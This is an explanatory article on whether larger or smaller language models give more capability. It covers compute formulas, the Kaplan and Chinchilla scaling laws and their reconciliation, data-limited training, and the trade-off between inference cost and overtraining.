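# Larger or smaller language models as the route to greater capability since 2023

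## Model size, data and compute, and the change of direction in 2023

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Between 2018 and early 2023 the leading models grew very fast, and each new, larger model was more capable than the last. That pattern broke after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The leading models of 2024 were better than GPT-4, though probably much smaller, and very large models have returned since 2025. It is therefore an open question whether larger or smaller models are the route to greater capability, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different questions.

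### What the numbers count

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To use a model, a computer splits text into tokens (usually a word or part of one) and calculates a probability for every possible next token through a long series of multiplications with the parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used web text for the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Its 16.2 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

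Most of the learning happens in pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The loss is the average error of these predictions. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 1.39 if it was 25%. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is never fully predictable. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant.

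Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, text or computation. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, provided the model had enough text to learn from. Adding only parameters or only text brought diminishing returns. The fall in loss was regular enough to plan around. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Loss is only a stand-in for capability, though, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

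In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, running one token through N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because this forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter and in each layer's input. Each of those two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight coding model (one whose parameters anyone can download), sets out this derivation. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. This total is called the training compute and is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

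*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the model takes 2 × 175 billion, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, for each token it reads or writes. At that rate, the total compute used to run GPT-3 equals its training compute after 900 billion tokens, three times the number of training tokens. This ratio is the same for a dense model of any size.

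Both formulas omit attention, the part of the calculation that compares each token with earlier ones. For GPT-3, with a window of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 1% to 2% to the computation per token. For a model of the same shape reading 128,000 tokens, a common window by 2024, it would add up to 86%. The formulas also measure arithmetic rather than financial cost, and the two can differ considerably when a model is serving users.

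### Sizes up to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in June 2018, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion the next year. Brown and colleagues list models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters from other developers between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which was ten times the size of any earlier dense model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest dense models as of early 2022, including Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. In the two years after GPT-3, developers used almost all their extra computation to make models larger and hardly changed the amount of training text. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion.

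The public record is much worse for GPT-4, because OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from leaks. In June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. In July *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a subscriber report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, put the model above 1 trillion. Details of the report then leaked, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) listed them: about 1.8 trillion parameters in all, 16 component "experts" of about 111 billion each, and 13 trillion training tokens. Later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide with a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE",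 which many took to be GPT-4. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the number, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*.

These accounts agree on the total but disagree on how it is divided, and outsiders can't tell how many independent sources they come from. The leaked figures are at least roughly consistent with one another. If GPT-4 used all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token, training it on 13 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ from the hardware and the length of the run, nearly seven times less. The leaked design explains most of the gap, because GPT-4 reportedly uses only two of its 16 experts for any one token. Two experts hold about 222 billion parameters, for which the same calculation gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

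### Smaller and more capable

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, calculated that the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if the earlier trend had continued. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, instead estimated from prices and speeds that they were about an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4, with roughly 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already compared the race for parameters to the old race for processor clock speed in April 2023, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

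Those two sizes are guesses. Meta's Llama models provide better evidence because their parameters are public. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares their test scores with those of a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters, beat that GPT-4 on a set of hard science questions (46.7% to 41.4%) and on competition mathematics (68.0% to 64.5%), but lost on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks (80.5% to 86.6%). The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had scored only 67.0% on HumanEval, according to OpenAI. That version still led Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by 86.4% to 83.6%. Within sixteen months, a model with perhaps one twenty-fifth of the original GPT-4's parameters had roughly matched it.

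Testing factual memory suggests a smaller difference in size between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,300 facts of graded obscurity and found that, among open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%. Taken at face value, that difference would make GPT-4o about 60% of the size of GPT-4, whereas Erdil estimated around an eighth. Li's method is coarse, with a 90% range from about a third of the estimate to three times it, and the same curve would give GPT-4 itself only some 620 billion parameters, a third of the reported figure. Still, the result is a reason to treat the claim that GPT-4o is an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4 as likely rather than measured.

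Training compute can grow a great deal while model size stays the same, so the change of direction does not mean that developers were spending less on training. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both included a 70-billion-parameter model. Meta trained the Llama 2 family on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion, according to *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), so the training compute of the 70B model rose 7.5-fold. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Meta's count (the formula gives the same number). That is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, although the Llama model has less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported parameter count. Erdil notes that developers can also spend compute on having existing models generate training text for the next one, which can cost large sums without adding parameters.

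In 2024, "scaling up" mostly meant training models for longer, and those models were no larger than before and often smaller. Whether this was the better route depends on the goal.

### Three meanings of "better"

A laboratory with a fixed amount of training compute wants the model size that gives the lowest loss. A company with millions of users pays for every answer, so it wants the best result for a given cost of use, and it may willingly use training compute inefficiently to get it. Users with a very hard problem and plenty of money care only about getting the highest capability available, whatever the price.

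The Llama 3 family shows how much the answers can differ. Meta reported the test scores and the 405B model's training compute, and the other compute figures are calculated from the two formulas.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of use (FLOP per token) | MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 48.3% | 51.9% |
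| Llama 3 70B | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 73.3% | 73.8% |

Suppose the training budget is what Meta spent on the smallest model, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule the money should have gone into a model of some 77 billion parameters, trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta built one a tenth as large and trained it ten times as long. Judged by loss for the training budget, that was a mistake. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the 20-to-1 rule is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget, and Meta had a different aim. It trained its smaller models far past that point on purpose, because they then do better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to use. For a customer who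 can afford 16 billion operations per token, the 8B model is the right choice and the 77-billion one is out of reach. And for a customer who can afford anything, neither is of interest, since the 405B model beat both of its smaller siblings on all but one of the tests in Meta's comparison. (The exception was a test of finding facts planted in a long text, where the 8B model scored 98.8% and the 405B model 98.1%.)

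In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues had trained a model close to the hypothetical 77-billion-parameter one. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and averaged 67.5% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 69.4% after a run that used only slightly more compute. Two years of improvement in data and methods separate the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller one was the better use of training compute. A 77-billion-parameter model built with Meta's data in 2024 would presumably have beaten both.

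Each token from the 405B model takes nearly six times as much computation as one from the 70B, for about six more points on MATH, and fifty times as much as one from the 8B. The 8B model can therefore make about fifty attempts of the same length with the computation the 405B needs for one answer. Whether this is a better use of computation depends on the budget. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reports experiments in which models of different sizes answered each question many times. With little computation per question, many samples from a small model gave the lowest error rate. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model needed about half the computation of a 34-billion one to reach similar accuracy. But the small models stopped improving with more samples, and larger models were more accurate at larger budgets. Across the range tested, the best model size grew almost sevenfold for every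 tenfold rise in the computation allowed per question.

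## How to divide a training budget between parameters and data

A laboratory with a fixed amount of training compute must choose between a larger model trained on less text and a smaller one trained on more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so at a fixed budget, doubling the parameters halves the tokens. Researchers look for the best split by training many small models, fitting a formula to their losses and extrapolating to the budget of the real run. OpenAI's researchers did this in 2020 and concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, but when DeepMind's researchers did it in 2022, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow together. Later work has mostly supported DeepMind's conclusion and has explained fairly precisely what produced the earlier result.

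### The formula and its minimum

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A/N^α is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers fit the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) to the results of real training runs. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as parameters and text increase. If α is 0.35, for example, ten times as many parameters make A/N^α 55% smaller.

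Because C = 6ND, a fixed compute budget C leaves D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which works out to:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more tokens, so shifting compute from one to the other gains nothing. Solving for the best N and D gives:

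N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The two exponents on C/6 add up to 1 and determine how a developer should divide any increase in compute. If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5, so a developer with ten times the compute should use 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. If α is smaller than β, the parameter shortfall shrinks more slowly, so more of the new compute has to go into parameters.

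### Two laws and a test

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI solved the same problem with a different formula. They ran most of their models through the same training schedule, 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, and read off the best model size for each amount of compute along the way. With compute C, the best size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model had about 5.4 times the parameters but trained on only 1.9 times the tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the Kaplan group's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

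The OpenAI paper also warned that its law conflicted with its data formula at very large budgets. The law predicted a lower loss than the formula allowed for so little text, so one of the two had to fail. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the conflict would begin at roughly a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher used two-thirds of that compute within about two years.

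Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each model size with four schedule lengths and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to estimate which size gave the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted the formula above to all the runs.

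| Method | Best parameters grow as | Best tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Parabolas at nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Formula fitted to all runs | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

The first method gives 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, 1.5 trillion for 67 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for a trillion parameters. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates. Under that rule, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

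DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU and did better on 51 of its 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four of the 62 tasks. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on almost every test given to both.

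Chinchilla's size doesn't explain all of its lead. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters at higher precision during training. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried the old and new set-ups on a 680-million-parameter model, the new one was clearly better. They also had only two large-scale runs to compare. But in a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, they used identical training settings for a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the optimal size under OpenAI's law, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the optimal size under their own. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

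### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from OpenAI's results to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment a model makes at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. OpenAI had used the same long schedule for every run, so a model evaluated partway through still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than it would have had under a shorter schedule ending at that point. This turned out to be a minor factor, though it was a reasonable guess.

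Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI result and then removed the suspected causes one at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent on C for the best model size after each successive change.

| Change to the set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAI's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
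| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which OpenAI had left out. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for a small part of a large model's compute, but leaving it out understated the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. Because the error shrank as models grew, it changed the slope of the fitted line.

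The next problem was the warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens in every run. The smallest models should have finished training before then, so they needed extra tokens to complete the warmup. This made small models appear to need more data than they did, and larger models appear to need less by comparison. The last correction mostly changed the batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments. With half a million tokens per batch, the small models made only a few hundred adjustments in total. The runs in the final row used no learning-rate decay and still gave DeepMind's exponent, which is strong evidence against DeepMind's own explanation.

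*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by algebra. OpenAI had counted parameters without the embeddings, the table that assigns a list of numbers to each vocabulary entry. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but make up half of them in a model with about 20 million. Pearce and Song rewrote DeepMind's law in terms of non-embedding parameters and simulated training runs over OpenAI's range of sizes. A fit to the simulated runs gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's published 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

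The two papers give different weight to the causes partly because they explain different numbers. OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88, and correcting for batch size lowered it to 0.73. Porian and colleagues started from the raw figure, so they had more to explain. Both papers lead to the conclusion that the recommendation to favour size came from extrapolating measurements of very small models.

### Correcting the Chinchilla coefficients

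DeepMind's third method also had a flaw. Its exponents of 0.46 and 0.54 look close to those from the other methods, but the fitted formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again.

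| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for best N, β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. It gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the first two methods. Its constants, especially B,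 are still quite uncertain.

With the corrected constants one can calculate where Gopher's loss came from. The values below follow from the formula and are not measurements.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total, including E | 2.000 | 1.974 |

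Gopher's size lowered its loss by 0.03, but its lack of training text raised it by almost 0.06. By the same formula, a model with the best split between parameters and data could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute.

Smaller errors in model size matter much less. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the optimal size is 73 billion parameters, and a model half or twice that size would have a loss only 0.005 higher. Cutting compute by about 16% while keeping the model size optimal would raise the loss by the same amount. Because loss changes so little near the optimum, developers don't need to know the best ratio of parameters to data very accurately, and they can train a model smaller than the optimum with little increase in loss.

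### Later fits and the ratio at larger budgets

Meta fitted its own scaling law before training Llama 3, using runs of up to 10²² FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the best number of tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is compute. Parameters therefore grew as C^0.47, and the ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about 15% with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. At 40 tokens per parameter, C = 240N², which also gives about 400 billion parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given 560 billion.

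Extrapolating by a factor of 3,800 magnifies small errors. At this budget, the two constants Meta published for its law give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, which implies a model of about 600 billion parameters. Rounding explains only part of the difference. Meta noted that the minimum became flatter as budgets grew, so a model of a somewhat different size would probably have performed nearly as well.

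Ratios from different laboratories are also hard to compare because a token isn't a fixed amount of text. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English and Llama 2's average 3.17, so 40 Llama 3 tokens hold about as much text as 50 Llama 2 tokens. Data quality also affects the best ratio. DeepSeek's researchers found that fewer tokens per parameter were needed when the data was better, as Besiroglu and colleagues note.

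Most later checks have supported growing parameters and data equally or nearly equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found that Chinchilla's guidance still held. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 ordinary language models and got the same exponent as Porian and colleagues. They also found that the best model is smaller when it trains on longer passages, because attention then takes up more of the compute.

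*Predictable Scale* (2025) presents the main challenge, a scaling law named Farseer. DeepMind's formula assumes that extra text benefits small and large models equally. Farseer drops this assumption and uses nine fitted constants instead of five. It fits the data better, and it implies that the best number of tokens per parameter keeps rising with compute. If so, the best models at current budgets are smaller than the rule of 20 suggests. However, the experiments behind Farseer stop at around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so calculating the ratio for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP means extrapolating more than ten-thousandfold.

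Such a dispute is hard to settle with small models, because quite different formulas fit them almost equally well. According to *Skaling* (2026), DeepMind's formula already accounts for 99.5% of the variation in Farseer's data. The paper proposes a law that combines elements of the OpenAI and DeepMind formulas. On the same data, this law had about half the error within the range of the fitted runs and a third of the error for larger models, but its advantage in the furthest extrapolation was within the noise. When the laws were fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the new one was six times as accurate even in the furthest extrapolation. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) treats such ambiguity as a general problem and borrows a term from statistics, the Rashomon effect, for the many different models that can describe one set of data. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech and colleagues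 (2026) argue that the parabolas bias the result, because a parabola is symmetrical, whereas by DeepMind's own formula the curve of loss against the logarithm of model size is lopsided unless α and β are equal.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters has a modest effect on the best model size. With r tokens per parameter and compute C, the best N is the square root of C/(6r), so doubling the ratio shrinks the model by only 29%. The best size would stop growing only if the ratio rose in proportion to compute, but in Meta's fit the ratio rises as C^0.06. The compute-optimal laws therefore explain why Gopher and its contemporaries were too large for their budgets, but not why leading models became smaller while budgets grew. Developers had other reasons to go far past the recommended ratio. *ÜberWeb* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained its small model Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500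 per parameter, which makes sense only if the cost of using the model matters.

### When there isn't enough text

All these laws assume that a developer can always get more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 36 trillion tokens are enough to train a dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 tokens per parameter, they are enough for a model half that size, which takes half the compute. A developer with a larger budget and no new text can make the model larger than the law recommends, repeat the text, or do both.

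If all the available data is in use and the model sees each token only once, the number of tokens D is fixed, and the parameter count is N = C/(6D), where C is compute. The best model size then grows in proportion to compute rather than to its square root. A data shortage is therefore a reason to build larger models, even for a laboratory that follows the DeepMind law. The gain is limited, because adding parameters cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^β.

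Repetition is the alternative. DeepMind itself went through Wikipedia 3.4 times while training Chinchilla, although the runs behind its law used less than one full pass over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested repetition directly with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. After that the benefit faded, and eventually further passes added nothing. Their formula for the effective amount of text is:

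D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes over the text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and ten passes are equivalent to one pass over 7.8 times as much. No amount of repetition raises this figure above about 16 times.

Combining this with the corrected DeepMind formula gives a rough idea of the options for a hypothetical developer that has trained a 1.8-trillion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens and now has ten times the compute.

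| Use of the new compute | Parameters | Passes over the text | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.8 trillion | 1 | 0.049 |
| Larger model only | 18 trillion | 1 | 0.035 |
| More passes only | 1.8 trillion | 10 | 0.037 |
| Both | 5.7 trillion | 3.2 | 0.033 |
| Both, with new text in place of repeats | 5.7 trillion | 1 | 0.033 |

On these numbers, a tenfold increase in compute without any new text loses almost nothing, provided the developer splits it between a larger model and more passes over the existing text. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the sizes used to fit either formula, so the small differences between the rows aren't reliable. It also probably overrates the 18-trillion-parameter model, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that surplus parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens. They recommended putting more of the extra compute into passes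 than into size.

More recent work makes a better case for size. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how best to train on a small fixed set of text, 200 million tokens, with unlimited compute. With standard settings, both more passes and more parameters eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorised their training text and did less well on new text. The remedy was to raise weight decay to about 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay constantly pulls the parameters toward zero, which discourages memorising. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, even at sizes far beyond what the rule of 20 would allow for so little text. Whether this carries over to trillions of tokens is unknown, but it suggests that surplus parameters helped little in earlier experiments partly because of the training settings.

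Others hope to change the exponents. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) replaced ordinary attention, which compares tokens in pairs, with a version that compares them in threes. They report better results from the same number of tokens and a steeper improvement with model size, and infer that tokens could grow more slowly than parameters. The standard formula implies the opposite for a fixed compute budget. The best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), so a larger α, the exponent for model size, means that less of the new compute should go into parameters. Their inference holds when text is limited but compute isn't, because each added parameter then improves results more for the same data.

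### Loss and usefulness

These laws predict only loss. A better split of the budget improves next-token prediction on text like the training text, but the laws don't predict whether the model can fix a program or prove a theorem. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in test scores. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, about 1%, but its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher, partly because of its better optimiser.

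For Llama 3, Meta dealt with the problem by adding a second step. It first used training compute to predict how much probability the model would give to a test's correct answers. It then converted that probability into a score with a separate curve, fitted partly to Llama 2 models. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and was only slightly too low. However, the second curve has to be fitted to models' results on each test, because it can't be derived from the formula in N and D.

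The formula also counts all tokens equally, whatever they contain. At the end of pretraining, Meta gave a version of its 8-billion-parameter model a small amount of high-quality mathematical text, including the practice problems that accompany GSM8k, a test of school arithmetic. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this improved the model's score on that test by 24% but made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

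## Why the cost of use favours smaller models trained for longer

The compute-optimal laws cover only the cost of training. The cost of using a model rises with its number of parameters but not with the amount of text it was trained on. A company with many users can therefore save money by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal, until it is as good as a larger one. Training then costs more, but the company pays for it only once and saves on every token the model processes in use.

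Running a popular model can easily take more energy than training it. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) cite figures from Google, where running models took 60% of the energy used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and from Meta, which reported a share of 65% for its language model in 2022. They also calculate that the emissions from running BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, would match those from training it after about 137 million queries, and large services now handle billions of queries a day.

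### Lifetime compute

For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and then serves T tokens to users, the total is about:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a paper from Databricks, uses this sum to reverse DeepMind's problem. It fixes the loss and the number of served tokens, rather than the compute, and looks for the N and D with the lowest lifetime compute. It assumes that two models with the same loss would get the same requests. No general formula gives N and D, so the paper solves for them numerically.

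The condition for the minimum is simple, however. For training alone, it is αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With T served tokens, the same calculation gives:

αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β

If the model serves few tokens compared with its training set, the bracket is close to 1 and DeepMind's ratio holds. If it serves three times as many tokens as it was trained on (T = 3D), use costs as much as training and the bracket is 2. The developer should then stop adding parameters when 1% more would lower the loss twice as much as 1% more training text, because each parameter also adds to the cost of use.

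In the Databricks paper, training a smaller model on more text saves little compute when demand is low and more as demand grows. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much text. To match a 13-billion-parameter model and serve 2 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 17% less compute for training and use combined. To match a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text needs 28% less.

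Counting operations understates the benefit of training a smaller model for longer. Chips typically run at about half their peak speed during training, but the paper assumes they run at only 1% of it while a model writes its answer, because the model has to produce tokens one at a time. On that assumption, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more operations than the alternative that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

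This argument depends on small models continuing to improve far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, a range DeepMind had hardly tested. The Databricks researchers trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout that range, and scores on a broad set of tests improved as it fell. However, only the smallest model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

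### A worked example

The Databricks calculations use DeepMind's original constants, while this example uses the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues. It starts from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's loss from limited parameters is 0.0815, and its loss from limited text is 0.0752. Halving the parameters multiplies the loss from limited parameters by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, which raises it to 0.1037. To keep the total loss the same, the loss from limited text has to fall to 0.0530, which takes about 3.6 trillion training tokens.

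Training the smaller model takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³, an increase of 1.8 × 10²³, but each token it serves takes 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations. After about 2.5 trillion served tokens, the smaller model therefore uses less compute overall. The Databricks paper uses 285 tokens as the average combined length of a request and its answer. At that length, a service with a billion requests a day would reach 2.5 trillion tokens in nine days.

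The same calculation for other sizes shows how quickly the text requirement grows. All the models in the table have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Served tokens to break even with 70B | Lifetime compute at 10 trillion served tokens (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | – | 19.9 |
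| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 | 0.9 trillion | 16.2 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 | 2.5 trillion | 14.7 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 11.7 | 6.5 trillion | 16.7 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 811 | 19.5 | 14 trillion | 23.5 |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 68.6 | 57 trillion | 71.6 |

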